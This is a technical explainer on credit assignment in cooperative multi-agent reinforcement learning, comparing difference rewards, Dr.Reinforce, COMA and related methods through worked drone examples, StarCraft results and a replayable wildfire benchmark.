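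In the multi-rover task, Dr.Reinforce and Dr.ReinforceR beat every other method at every team size, and Dr.ReinforceR generally matched Dr.Reinforce, which knew the true rewards. Their lead shrank as the team grew. Castellini and colleagues suggest that, on a crowded grid, difference rewards send every agent towards the same neglected landmark, which leaves another uncovered.

Dr.ReinforceR also did best in the predator–prey task, but independent REINFORCE and the local estimate came close, even with larger teams. Each predator can help just by learning to stay near the prey, so solving the credit assignment problem made little difference. COMA did extremely badly, worse even than the centralised critic.

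The ranking depends partly on tuning. In the 2020 preprint by Castellini and colleagues, COMA learned good multi-rover policies with three agents, and Dr.ReinforceR fell short of exact difference rewards in larger teams. The preprint's learning rates differed from those in the later article, and its reward network had one hidden layer of 256 units instead of two of 128. In both versions, Castellini and colleagues tuned the learning rates on three agents and reused them for five and eight. The most consistent finding is that exact difference rewards worked well, but how close a learned model comes to them depends on the network.

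### How wrong are the predictions?

To see why the reward network did better than COMA's critic, Castellini and colleagues compared the predictions of each with the true values. They tested both on situations that the trained policies had produced and on situations drawn uniformly from all states and joint actions. The uniform set matters because counterfactuals involve actions that the agents rarely take. They divided each error by the range of the predicted quantity and estimated the true Q-values from 100 simulated continuations.

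In the published article, the reward network's errors were low on both sets and for all team sizes. COMA's critic had larger errors, especially in the multi-rover task, where some exceeded the whole range of true Q-values. In the predator–prey task, its error on the uniform set was very low for larger teams, but this was no advantage, because the critic had accurately learned the value of a bad joint policy, under which most situations led to no reward and so gave the team little to learn from.

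Castellini and colleagues also added artificial noise to the rewards used in the baseline, using 1,000 noise samples with three agents. Normal and uniform noise did little harm, but masking, which replaced random rewards with 0, did more. Suppose drones 2 and 3 are at the 10-point and 6-point sites, and drone 1 chooses evenly between the 10-point and 4-point sites. It goes to the 4-point site and the team earns 20, whereas the team would have earned 16 if it had gone to the 10-point site. The correct baseline is ½ × 20 + ½ × 16 = 18, so drone 1's credit is 2. If one prediction is 0.4 too high and the other 0.4 too low, the baseline is still 18. If masking turns the 20 in the baseline into 0, the baseline falls to 8 and the credit rises to 12. Masking did less damage in the predator–prey task, where most rewards were already 0.

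This test may overstate the harm to learning. The same wrong baseline would apply if drone 1 had gone to the 10-point site, so the credits for both choices would be 10 too high and would still differ by 4. Within a single step, an error in the baseline makes the updates noisier but does not favour the wrong action.

### StarCraft, and what a one-step reward misses

Dr.ReinforceR also ran on the StarCraft II combat benchmark, where each unit sees only its surroundings. Exact difference rewards could not be computed there because the game could not return rewards for actions the units had not taken. Over ten runs per map against the "Very Hard" computer opponent, Dr.ReinforceR's return was almost never lower than that of the other methods. It clearly beat COMA on several maps with mixed unit types and did well on a map with 25 units per side. But on some of the harder maps, a higher return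 did not bring many more wins.

The exception was the map so_many_baneling, where COMA did well and Dr.ReinforceR did not. Castellini and colleagues suspect that difference rewards taught each unit to take the action with the largest immediate reward, such as hitting an enemy in range, so the team never reached the larger reward for winning. This fits a weakness of the aristocrat utility: on average it gives an agent no credit for reaching a better state, and adding later difference rewards to ΔG does not change that. The convergence proof for Dr.Reinforce does not account for this because it treats the later baselines as independent of the agent's current action. Castellini and colleagues suggest that using Q-values could help on such a map, since a Q-value includes later rewards.

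## Can a learned critic supply the counterfactual?

A Q-value includes the rewards that come after an action, so a counterfactual built from Q-values can credit a drone for recharging now and photographing a site later. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues built COMA on this idea in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017). They wanted something like a difference reward for StarCraft, where a training program cannot rewind the game to try another action. COMA trains a critic to predict the team's future reward and uses it to compute both terms of the difference. Amato describes this as using a learned critic instead of a model of the environment.

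### One pass per agent

COMA uses centralised training with decentralised execution. The agents share one recurrent policy network, which receives each agent's own observations, past actions and identity label.

A critic with one output per joint action would need almost ten million outputs for ten drones with five actions each. COMA's critic avoids this by evaluating one agent at a time. It takes the state, that agent's observation and identity, and its teammates' actions, and outputs one Q-value for each action the agent could have taken. Ten drones therefore need ten passes with five outputs each, which can run as one batch, while a reward network would need 50 evaluations.

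With this design, the critic's input contains the actions of drones 2 and 3 when it evaluates drone 1, and the actions of drones 1 and 3 when it evaluates drone 2. The joint action that the drones took has only one true Q-value, but the network can return a different estimate of it for each drone. *Semi-On-Policy Training for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2021) removes this inconsistency by proposing a critic that always takes a complete joint action as input. That critic needs a separate input for each action of each agent, so the ten drones again need 50 inputs.

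The critic learns from the team reward. Its target is a weighted average of several estimates of the return, which use one, two, or more observed rewards followed by the critic's own prediction. A parameter λ sets how much weight the estimates with more observed rewards get, and Foerster and colleagues used 0.8. In each training cycle, the program plays a batch of episodes, updates the critic on them, uses the updated critic to compute every agent's credit, updates the policies, and discards the episodes. Huang attributes COMA's poor sample efficiency to discarding the episodes, since a method with a replay memory could use each one many times.

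### A counterfactual advantage in numbers

The credit that agent i receives is its counterfactual advantage:

A_i(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b π_i(b | h_i) Q(s, (a_-i, b)),

where h_i is what agent i has observed and done so far. The subtracted sum is the counterfactual baseline. The formula is the aristocrat utility with Q-values in place of rewards.

Suppose drones 2 and 3 photograph the 10-point and 6-point sites, and drone 1 can join drone 2, photograph the 4-point site or recharge. The critic's Q-values for these actions are 30, 33 and 36. Recharging has the highest value because a full battery will let drone 1 reach more sites later. If drone 1 currently chooses the three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the baseline is

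0.5 × 30 + 0.3 × 33 + 0.2 × 36 = 32.1.

| Drone 1's action | Probability | Team reward now | Aristocrat utility | Q-value | Counterfactual advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-point site | 0.5 | 16 | −1.2 | 30 | −2.1 |
| 4-point site | 0.3 | 20 | 2.8 | 33 | 0.9 |
| Recharge | 0.2 | 16 | −1.2 | 36 | 3.9 |

The aristocrat utility favours the 4-point site because it counts only the current step. The counterfactual advantage favours recharging, so each time drone 1 recharges, the policy update makes recharging more likely.

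As the policy settles on one action, the baseline approaches that action's Q-value and its advantage shrinks. If drone 1 recharged 98% of the time and split the rest evenly among its other actions, the baseline would be 35.91 and the advantage of recharging only 0.09. Foerster and colleagues attribute their method's more stable training to this, compared with a critic that estimates only the value of the state.

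### Why the baseline adds no bias

The baseline depends on the state, the teammates' actions and the agent's policy, but not on the action the agent happened to take. Its average contribution to the update is therefore zero:

Σ_a π_i(a) ∇ log π_i(a) · b = b Σ_a ∇ π_i(a) = b ∇ 1 = 0.

The first step uses the identity π ∇ log π = ∇π, and the second holds because the probabilities always sum to 1.

We can check the cancellation for drone 1. Suppose its network computes a score for each action and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. When the drone recharges, the baseline term pushes the score for recharging down by 32.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 25.68. When the drone does anything else, the term pushes that score up by 32.1 × 0.2 = 6.42. The drone recharges one time in five, so the average push is −0.2 × 25.68 + 0.8 × 6.42 = 0. The average would not be zero if the baseline were, say,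 32.1 after recharging and 20 otherwise.

This argument also gets around the self-consistency problem that led Wolpert and Tumer to avoid the aristocrat utility. COMA's baseline changes with the policy too, but its average effect on the update is zero under any policy.

Foerster and colleagues prove that COMA converges to a locally optimal policy. The proof requires a critic of a special form, trained with λ = 1, that learns much faster than the policies change. Their experiments used λ = 0.8 and ordinary neural networks, so the guarantee does not strictly cover them.

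The proof that the baseline is harmless also covers only the subtracted term. The critic estimates the other term, Q(s, a), too, and an error there does favour the wrong action. If the critic overrates recharging by 5, the baseline rises by 1, so the advantage of recharging rises from 3.9 to 7.9. The advantages of the other two actions fall by 1 each, which makes the advantage of the 4-point site negative. Dr.ReinforceR, the method of Castellini and colleagues, is less exposed to this problem because its first term is the observed reward.

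### The noise that remains

*Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) analyses how much variance COMA's baseline removes. A centralised critic adds variance to the updates, compared with giving each agent a separate critic that averages over its teammates' actions, and the added variance can grow linearly with the number of agents. With COMA's baseline, the limit on the added variance no longer depends on the number of agents. The extra variance that remains comes from the agent's own random choices.

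In an example from Kuba and colleagues, an agent chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the actions are worth 2, 1 and 100. COMA's baseline is 11.7, so the advantages are −9.7, −10.7 and 88.3. Nine times in ten, the update makes the chosen action a little less likely, and one time in ten it makes the best action much more likely. Kuba and colleagues derived the baseline with the lowest variance, which gives rare actions more weight than the policy does. In this example it is 43.7, and it reduces the variance of the update from 1,015 to 673. Using it in COMA improved performance in StarCraft.

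Their analysis assumes that the critic's values are exact. This assumption matters a great deal in the example, because the third action contributes 10 of the baseline's 11.7 points. The agent takes that action only one time in ten, so the critic has the least data on its value.

### StarCraft in 2017

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in small StarCraft battles against the game's built-in computer player. Both sides had the same units: three marines, five marines, five wraiths (flying units), or two dragoons and three zealots. A program controlled each unit separately, and each unit could see only as far as it could shoot. The team reward was the damage inflicted minus half the damage taken, plus 10 points for each kill and a bonus of at least 200 for a win.

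"Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients" compared COMA with versions that lacked one of its parts. The independent learners had separate critics that received only their own unit's observations. Another version had a central critic that estimated the state's value. The version most similar to COMA, central-QV, had a central critic for joint actions but subtracted the state's value instead of the counterfactual baseline. The table gives average win percentages over 35 runs.

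| Battle | Better independent learner | Central state value | Central-QV | COMA | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 83 | 87 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 67 | 71 | 81 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 65 | 76 | 82 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 27 | 36 | 39 | 47 | 63 |

COMA had the highest average win rate of the learning methods in every battle. The counterfactual baseline added 4 to 10 points over central-QV, although their 95% confidence intervals overlap in every battle except the one with wraiths. In the battle with three marines, the central critic accounts for most of the gain over independent learning. In the mixed battle, COMA won fewer games on average than a simple rule under which units run into range and attack one enemy at a time. COMA's best run there won 65% of games, while a published centralised controller that saw the whole map won 90%.

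These win rates measure how well the critic trains policies, not whether it gives each unit the right credit. No one could check the credit in StarCraft, because the game cannot be replayed from the same moment with a different action.

### A wildfire that can be replayed

Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, built a simulator called FLARE for this check. It can save any moment of a fire, including the state of the random number generator, and replay it with different actions. The fire spreads at random over a grid of 64 × 64 cells for at most 100 steps, while eight agents (four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft) try to contain it. At each step, each agent picks one of 20 actions, which combine a move with a way of treating cells, such as wetting them or clearing a strip down to bare soil. Some rules link the agents.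 For example, an aircraft cannot drop water next to a ground crew. The team reward is minus the burning added in that step, as a fraction of the map.

Moghaddasi trained teams with MAPPO, a version of PPO for several agents, and varied only the signal the agents learned from. PPO limits how far a single update can move the policy, and in FLARE its baseline comes from a critic that observes the whole fire. Each signal had eight runs (seeds) of about three million agent steps each. After training, every team fought the same thirty new fires. The burn score is the time each cell spent burning, capped and averaged over the map, so lower is better. Each figure below is the mean of the middle four of the eight runs.

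| Signal | What each agent learns from | Burn score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | The team reward | 26.6% |
| Local reward | The number of cells it treated on or next to burning cells | 24.7% |
| Replayed difference reward | The burning that its treatment prevented in that step | 20.9% |
| Learned credit | The counterfactual advantage from a COMA-style critic | 27.0% |

To compute an agent's difference reward, the program replays the step without that agent's treatment and compares how much burns. The agent gets nothing for repeating a teammate's treatment or for a treatment that saves nothing in that step, while under the local reward it is rewarded for both. Difference rewards beat the shared and local rewards in all eight pairs of runs with the same seed, and they beat the shared reward by 5.8 percentage points (95% interval 3.7 to 7.7).

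The replay covers a single step, so a crew that only walks towards the fire earns nothing in that step. But MAPPO also counts later rewards, so the crew still gets credit for the walk once it starts treating cells. This works because the default is "no treatment" and the later credits are positive. With the aristocrat utility, the later credits would average zero. A crew still earns nothing when a strip it cleared stops the fire ten steps later, which may be why the ground crews in the one fire that Moghaddasi illustrates mostly sprayed water directly on the flames.

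The two replays of a step use common random numbers. In a test on 32 saved moments, under an earlier version of the rules, Moghaddasi gave them independent draws instead, and the variance of the credit rose 934-fold. Random differences in how the fire spread outweighed the effect of one crew, so about 47% of the credits were negative, even though a treatment can never increase burning in this simulator.

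Difference rewards kept their advantage when the rules changed. When ground crews had to carry and refill their water and could also start cleared strips from burned ground, the burn score was 11.3% with difference rewards, 17.5% with the local reward and 21.2% with the shared reward. But these results all come from one simulator and one learning algorithm. Under the earlier rules, a scripted strategy with a full view of the fire still beat every trained team on fires with three starting points and when the team had more aircraft. Difference rewards also needed up to eight extra simulated fire steps for every real one. The comparison gave every signal the same number of agent steps and did not count these extra steps.

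### Why learned credit did no better than the shared reward

On average, teams with learned credit had 0.4 points more burned than teams with the shared reward. This is well within the one-point difference that Moghaddasi had decided in advance to treat as negligible. The result still needs to be read with caution, because half of the eight policies had stopped learning. The policy network gives each action a score, and the training code limits the scores to between −10 and 10 before turning them into probabilities. Once every score is outside that range, a small change in the weights doesn't change the probabilities, so the gradient is zero. Moghaddasi calls such policies saturated. Two of the four saturated policies ended up with the same fixed action and scored identically on all thirty fires.

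Saturation does not seem to explain the poor result. The four policies that could still learn averaged 26.9%, against 26.7% for shared-reward runs with the same seeds. Moghaddasi also retrained all eight without the limit on scores. Most kept learning, and they reached 27.3%, worse than the shared reward in every pair. Under the earlier rules, Moghaddasi had tried twelve settings of the critic, with different learning rates, network sizes and values of λ, and none beat the shared reward.

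### Grading the critic's credit

Moghaddasi tested what the four critics with unsaturated policies had learned, using eight saved moments for each critic. For every agent at each moment, the program replayed each of the 20 actions to the end of the episode 16 times, with the same random draws for all 20, for a total of 20,480 replays per critic. The average return from an action's replays estimates its true Q-value, and subtracting the policy's average over all 20 actions gives a replay-based estimate of the counterfactual advantage.

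The critics did well on the usual test: their predictions explained between 91% and 95% of the variation in the team's return (an R-squared of 0.91 to 0.95). But the error in a critic's credit was 9 to 16 times the size of the replayed credit, which is the error from giving every action a credit of zero.

One critic's errors show how both results can hold. Its typical error in predicting the return was 0.0117. When it compared two actions of the same agent, most of this error was common to both and cancelled, leaving a typical error of 0.0013 in the credit, but the replayed credit was only about 0.00014. Most of the variation in returns comes from how far the fire has already spread, which is part of the critic's input, and a single action by one agent barely changes the outcome. In 19 to 47 of the 64 cases tested for each critic, none of the 20 actions made any difference in any replay,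 but the critics still assigned credit.

The true overestimate is probably larger, because random noise in the replays inflates the replayed credit. When Moghaddasi raised the number of replays from 16 to 64 per action and added moments from earlier in the episode, the ratio rose to between 20 and 42.

A credit that is too large by a constant factor would not affect PPO, which rescales the advantages in each batch. The order of the actions matters more, and the evidence on it is incomplete. With 16 replays, the replayed credit was about as large as its random error, so it could not show which of an agent's actions was best. Moghaddasi replayed one critic's moments 256 times per action and still did not reach the precision set in advance. The replays therefore show that the size of the credit was wrong, but not how often the critic rated the wrong action best.

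Comparing a critic's rankings for different agents tests the order without replays. Each critic ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, with a typical rank correlation of 0.98 or 0.99, where 1 means the same order. The agents were in different places and had different equipment, so their best actions should often have differed. Untrained critics ranked the actions just as similarly across agents, which suggests that training had taught the critics almost nothing about individual agents.

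### Actions that nobody took

The baseline needs values for all 20 of each agent's actions, but after a step the critic's only training target is the return that followed the joint action the team took. Each agent's 19 other actions have no target.

Suppose drone 1 joined drone 2 at the 10-point site every time this situation came up in the training data. The critic's value for that action is 30, which fits the observed returns. If we change its value for recharging from 36 to 86, the training error stays the same, because no data point involves recharging here. But the baseline rises by 0.2 × 50 = 10, so drone 1's credit for joining drone 2 falls from −2.1 to −12.1. In general, adding x to the value of an action b that was never taken in that situation changes the credit for the action taken by −π_i(b) × x without changing the fit. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the critic assigns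 credit accurately.

Moghaddasi's proof of this assumes that the critic can output any value for any input. A neural network cannot, because it uses the same weights for many situations, so what it learns about recharging elsewhere affects its estimate here. Sharing weights can help, but it makes the estimate depend on how the network generalises, and the near-identical rankings suggest that it generalised badly in FLARE. The problem would also disappear with enough data if agents tried every action in every situation. Huang's account of COMA relies on this condition, and assumes that agents with few actions will have tried each one often enough. Foerster and colleagues encouraged this by giving every action a minimum probability.

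The condition is hard to meet in a team, because the critic's input includes the teammates' actions. FLARE's eight agents have 20⁸ joint actions, about 25.6 billion, and a training run has fewer than 400,000 team steps. Even if the same situation came up a million times and every agent acted at random, the chance of having seen a particular alternative, in which one agent acts differently and its teammates act the same, would be about 1 in 25,600. Trained policies are less random, so they repeat themselves more and seldom try the alternatives.

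Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, studied the same difficulty for a single agent learning from a fixed dataset. They use the term "extrapolation error" for the gap between the values computed from the data and the true values. They proved that in a deterministic environment, a learner can avoid this error by considering only actions that appear in the data. COMA's baseline cannot do this as it stands, because it averages over every action the policy might choose.

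Moghaddasi tried to fill the gap by replaying some untaken actions for one step during training and training the critic on the results as well. This lowered the burn score from 27.3% to 26.9%, which was still worse than the shared reward in all eight pairs. The replays covered only 4 of the 19 untaken actions at 128 of the 4,096 agent steps in each update. In a small trial with three seeds, Moghaddasi also gave each type of agent its own output layer. Together with the replayed data, this made the rankings differ between agents, and their correlation fell from about 0.98 to between 0.14 and 0.30. However, the burn score stayed at 26.9%, and two of the three policies froze. Training the critic on replays of more than one step remains untested.

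Another option is to avoid valuing untaken actions one by one. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Teng and colleagues, 2021) does this with a method called MA-POCA, in which a separate baseline network receives every agent's observations and the teammates' actions, but not agent i's action. Trained on the returns that followed, the network learns the average over agent i's own choices, which COMA computes by adding up separate values. The credit is then the return estimated from the observed rewards minus this baseline. For drone 1, the network would learn to output about 32.1 without ever estimating the value of recharging. The resulting credit is noisier than COMA's because the observed rewards include all the luck of that episode.

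Cohen and colleagues designed MA-POCA for teams whose members can drop out, like a drone whose battery dies before the team receives a reward it helped earn. The usual solution gives the critic a placeholder for each missing agent. MA-POCA instead processes only the active agents, using attention, a network layer that accepts any number of inputs. Over ten runs per task, it learned slightly faster than COMA when the team stayed the same size and much faster when agents came and went. But the version of COMA in these tests also subtracted a learned baseline from the observed return, so the experiments measure the benefit of attention but not how much this way of assigning credit improves on the original COMA's.

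## What happens when a difference reward enters a Q-learning update?

An agent that learns from the team reward stores transitions (s, a_i, r, s′) in its replay memory. To learn from its own contribution, it stores (s, a_i, D_i, s′) instead, and its TD target becomes

y_i = D_i + γ max Q_i(s′, a′_i),

where the maximum runs over agent i's own actions. If each drone sees only part of the state, its observation history takes the place of s. The loss, the target network and the random batches stay as they were. But the Q-value now means something else: Q_i estimates agent i's own future difference rewards, not the team's future reward.

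In the opening position, drones 1 and 2 are at the 10-point site and drone 3 is at the 6-point site, so r = 16 and D_1 = 0. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the best next value is 30 for a network trained on team rewards and 8 for one trained on difference rewards. Drone 1's target is 16 + 27 = 43 in the first network and 0 + 7.2 = 7.2 in the second. If drone 1 photographs the 4-point site instead and the next state is worth the same, the targets are 47 and 11.2. The gap is 4 points in both networks, which is less than a tenth of 47 but more than a third of 11.2. The team-reward targets also rise and fall with how well drones 2 and 3 do at each step.

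Setting every positive reward to 1, as Mnih and colleagues did on Atari, would turn team rewards of 16 and 20 both into 1. Difference rewards of 0 and 4 would stay distinct, but 4 and 10 would both become 1, so this clipping would break the alignment between D_i and the team reward.

Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2020) combined DQN with a counterfactual reward in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Reward*. Their algorithm, CoRe, computes how the team reward would differ if an agent had taken other actions while its teammates kept theirs. They tested it with decentralised DQN on a simplified version of Pig Chase, a game in which players cooperate to catch a pig. CoRe learned significantly more efficiently and reached better results than DQN variants trained on the team reward. It also did well in games of different sizes. An older method, QUICR-learning (Q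 Updates with Immediate Counterfactual Rewards), also uses counterfactual rewards in Q-learning. *Quicker Q-Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* reports that it performed up to thirty times as well as conventional Q-learning in the largest grid worlds tested.

### When to calculate the reward

The program can calculate D_i when the agents act, then store the result, or it can store the joint action and calculate D_i each time it draws the transition for a batch.

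With a known reward formula and a fixed default action, the program gets the same D_i whether it does the calculation when storing a transition or when replaying it. D_i depends only on the state, the joint action and the default, and none of these changes while the transition is in memory. Calculating it once, at storage, takes less computation. If the program trains on one batch of 32 transitions for every new step, it draws each transition 32 times on average, so ten drones would need 320 counterfactuals per step instead of 10.

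When difference rewards come from a simulator, computing them before storing the transitions also saves memory. To rerun a step in FLARE, Moghaddasi has to restore the agents' positions, water and timers as well as the fire. Storing all of this for a million transitions would take far more memory than storing one number per agent.

A learned reward model is a reason to compute the difference reward D_i when a transition is sampled from memory rather than when it is stored, because the model's predictions improve during training. A stored value would keep the errors the model made at the time for as long as the transition stays in memory. Recalculating D_i each time the transition is sampled uses the current model but requires more network evaluations.

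### Rewards that go out of date

A baseline that depends on the agent's policy causes a different problem. The aristocrat utility, which Castellini and colleagues use in Dr.Reinforce, subtracts the average reward over the agent's actions, weighted by its current action probabilities. Dr.Reinforce uses each episode soon after collecting it, so these probabilities hardly change in that time. With a replay memory, they can change a lot between storing a transition and sampling it.

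Suppose there is also a 2-point site, and drones 2 and 3 are at the 10-point and 6-point sites. The team earns 16 if drone 1 joins drone 2, 18 if it goes to the 2-point site and 20 if it goes to the 4-point site. Early in training, drone 1 joins drone 2 80% of the time and goes to the 2-point site 20% of the time. Its baseline is 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 18 = 16.4, so its difference reward for visiting the 2-point site is 1.6. Later, it goes to the 4-point site 90% of the time and joins drone 2 otherwise. The baseline is then 19.6, and the difference reward for visiting the 4-point site is only 0.4. If the memory holds both rewards, Q-learning gives the 2-point site a higher value than the 4-point site, although the team earns 2 points less there. Under the later policy, the reward for visiting the 2-point site would have been −1.6.

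A program that can compute the rewards can avoid this by storing the team reward for each action the agent could have taken, then averaging those rewards using the agent's current action probabilities each time it samples the transition. For three drones with five actions each, that takes 13 numbers per transition, one for the actual reward and four for each drone's alternatives. A fixed default action such as "do nothing" is simpler, and gives the two visits rewards of 2 and 4 however old they are.

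Even with a fixed default, the replay memory contains the teammates' old behaviour. When drone 1 joined drone 2 at the 10-point site, D_1 was 0. If drone 2 now flies elsewhere, D_1 for the same move would be 10. The stored difference reward stays accurate only when the agents' contributions add up, because the teammates' contributions then cancel. Even then, the stored next state depends on what the teammates did.

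The two remedies of Foerster and colleagues for experience replay, importance weights and fingerprints, apply to these old teammates. The importance weight multiplies a transition's squared TD error, so it works with D_i exactly as with r:

loss = [π_-i(a_-i | s) now / π_-i(a_-i | s) then] × (y_i − Q_i)².

The weight contains only the teammates' probabilities, so it cannot correct a baseline that came from agent i's own old policy. It is also approximate when agents see only part of the state. To limit extreme weights, Foerster and colleagues raised each one to the power 1/(n − 1) for n agents, kept it between 0.01 and 2, and divided it by its running average. Most weights were still tiny once the agents explored little, so few stored transitions had much influence.

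Foerster and colleagues' fingerprint adds the training iteration and the current exploration rate to each agent's input. The exploration rate fell from 1 to 0.02 over the first 1,500 of 2,500 training episodes. In principle, the fingerprint should also help with old baselines, but they tested it only with the team reward.

In StarCraft battles with three or five marines on each side, agents without a replay memory did poorly, and agents with an ordinary replay memory did better in every case despite the outdated data. With feedforward networks, which see only the current observation, fingerprints improved performance greatly and importance weights improved it slightly. Using both brought no further gain.

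The gains were smaller with recurrent networks, and neither remedy helped in the battle with three marines. A recurrent network can infer the stage of training from the history, since many random-looking moves by teammates indicate an episode from early in training. Foerster and colleagues confirmed this by predicting the exploration rate fairly well from the network's internal state. This suggests that a team of recurrent DQNs may not need fingerprints, whatever reward it learns from, but that switching off replay to avoid stale data would be a mistake.

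### Two doors

Old data is a problem of estimation. A difference reward can also lead Q-learning to the wrong policy when every estimate is exact.

Suppose drone 1 must open one of two doors, and opening a door earns nothing in itself. Door A lets its two teammates into a hall, where they photograph sites worth 10 points in the next step, whatever drone 1 does in that step. Behind door B is a site worth 5 points that only drone 1 can reach, so the team earns 5 if drone 1 photographs it and 0 if drone 1 does nothing. The difference reward is the team reward minus what the team would have earned in the same step if drone 1 had done nothing. With γ = 1, the best total after door A is 10 under the team reward and 0 under the difference reward, while the best total after door B is 5 under both.

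| Signal | Door A, step 1 | Door A, step 2 | Door A, total | Door B, step 1 | Door B, step 2 | Door B, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Difference reward, default "do nothing" | 0 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 − 0 = 5 | 5 |

Q-learning on difference rewards assigns a value of 0 to door A and 5 to door B, so it picks B, which leaves the team 5 points worse off. More data, a larger network or better exploration would not change this, because these are the correct Q-values for the rewards it receives.

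Each difference reward in the table is aligned within its own step. Behind either door, drone 1 cannot raise its own reward without raising the team's. The trouble comes from adding up the steps:

Σ γ^t D_i,t = Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t) − Σ γ^t R(s_t, (a_-i,t, c_i)).

The alignment proof for one step requires the subtracted term to be the same whichever action the agent takes. Here the subtracted sum is what the team would earn by default in the states that the agent's choices led to, which is 10 after door A and 0 after door B. An agent that leads its team into a good position has more subtracted from its later rewards, because the good position raises the default.

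The aristocrat utility does not solve this. After door A it is 0. After door B, if drone 1 photographs the site with probability q, photographing it earns 5 − 5q. Q-learning updates with the value of the best next action, so door B has the higher value until q reaches 1, when both doors are worth 0.

FLARE has a milder form of the same incentive. An agent can prevent more burning in a single step when the fire is large, so a learner that sums Moghaddasi's difference rewards could in theory gain by letting the fire grow. Teams trained on these rewards still beat those trained on the shared reward, so the benefit of a less noisy signal outweighed any such distortion in that simulator.

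### What the proof for Dr.Reinforce misses

Castellini and colleagues offer a proof that seems to rule out the two-door failure for policy gradients. Dr.Reinforce's discounted sum of aristocrat utilities amounts to subtracting this baseline from the team's return G_t:

B_t = Σ_l γ^l Σ_b π_i(b | s_t+l) R(s_t+l, (a_-i,t+l, b)).

"Difference Rewards Policy Gradients" includes a lemma showing that the subtraction in the difference reward leaves the average update unchanged. The paper concludes from this that Dr.Reinforce converges to a local optimum of the team's return, as ordinary policy gradients do.

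The proof takes B_t outside a sum over the agent's current action a_t, the same step used to show that COMA's baseline does not bias the policy gradient. This is valid for the first term of B_t (l = 0), which contains only the current state and the teammates' current actions. The later terms contain s_t+1, s_t+2 and so on, which depend on a_t, so they cannot be taken outside the sum.

In the two-door example, suppose drone 1 opens each door half the time and, behind door B, photographs the site half the time. The later baseline is 10 after door A and 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 after door B. With one softmax score per door and even odds, raising door A's score by a small amount raises its probability by a quarter of that amount and lowers door B's by the same. The baseline's average contribution to the update is therefore 0.25 × 10 − 0.25 × 2.5 = 1.875, but by the lemma it should be 0.

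The team's return pushes door A's score up by 1.875 on average as well, since it too averages 10 after door A and 2.5 after door B. The two cancel exactly, so Dr.Reinforce's average update to the choice of door is zero for any probabilities. Drone 1 will learn to photograph the site behind door B, but on average its updates won't push it towards door A. It can settle on opening door B half the time, for an average of 7.5 points, even though a small change in its policy would earn the team more. This is a counterexample to the convergence claim for tasks with more than one step.

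A fixed default does worse here. The difference return is 0 after door A and averages 2.5 after door B, so the average update lowers door A's score by 0.625.

These results don't contradict the good performance of Dr.Reinforce in the gridworlds. In the rover task, moving towards an uncovered landmark raises the team reward at once, so a learner that credits only immediate gains can still find good policies. The proof also becomes valid if the program subtracts only the current step's baseline and leaves the later team rewards alone:

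G_t − Σ_b π_i(b | s_t) R(s_t, (a_-i,t, b)).

This signal correctly averages 10 after door A and 2.5 after door B. But it removes the teammates' noise only from the current step, and in a long episode most of the noise comes from later steps.

### Subtracting after adding up

Differencing Q-values avoids the two-door problem by changing the order of operations. The learner first adds up the team's future rewards and then subtracts the counterfactual:

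Q(s, a) − Q(s, (a_-i, c_i)).

If doing nothing means staying outside, where the team earns 0, then door A is worth 10 − 0 = 10 and door B is worth 5 − 0 = 5. Both subtractions start from the state in front of the doors, so they subtract the same term and cannot change the doors' order. COMA also subtracts such a term, but uses an average over the agent's policy instead of the default action.

The Q-values have to be learned from the noisy team reward, and they have to be accurate even for actions that the agents rarely take. The subtraction also does not help a learner that picks the action with the highest joint Q-value, since subtracting the same number from every option does not change their ranking. The difference is useful for training something else, such as a policy that each drone can run on its own observations.

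### Potential-based difference rewards

Another repair keeps the reward-based approach and adds a correction for the next state. It builds on reward shaping, which means giving a learner extra rewards to guide it. Careless shaping can backfire. In a well-known case, a learner that received extra reward for keeping a bicycle upright rode in circles and never reached its destination. Potential-based shaping avoids this by giving each state s a potential Φ(s) and adding only the change in potential:

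r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode, the potential of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the final state has potential 0, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s_0), where s_0 is the starting state. The agent's choices cannot affect this amount, so the extra rewards don't change which policy is best.

In a team, the corresponding guarantee is that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Shaping can still change which equilibrium the agents reach. *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) uses this to combine shaping with difference rewards in two ways.

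Counterfactual as Potential, or CaP, keeps the team reward and uses the counterfactual as the potential. Φ(s) is the score the team would get in state s without agent i, which gives

r + γR(s′_-i) − R(s_-i).

In the door example, the potential is 0 outside, 10 behind door A and 0 behind door B. Opening door A earns drone 1 a reward of 0 + 10 − 0 = 10, and the next step earns 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. Opening door B earns 0, and the next step earns 5. The totals of 10 and 5 match those for the team reward, so Q-learning picks door A. It also helps that drone 1 gets the credit in the step when it opens the door. In this example r − Φ(s) is the difference reward, so the only new term is γΦ(s′), which credits drone 1 for what its teammates can now earn.

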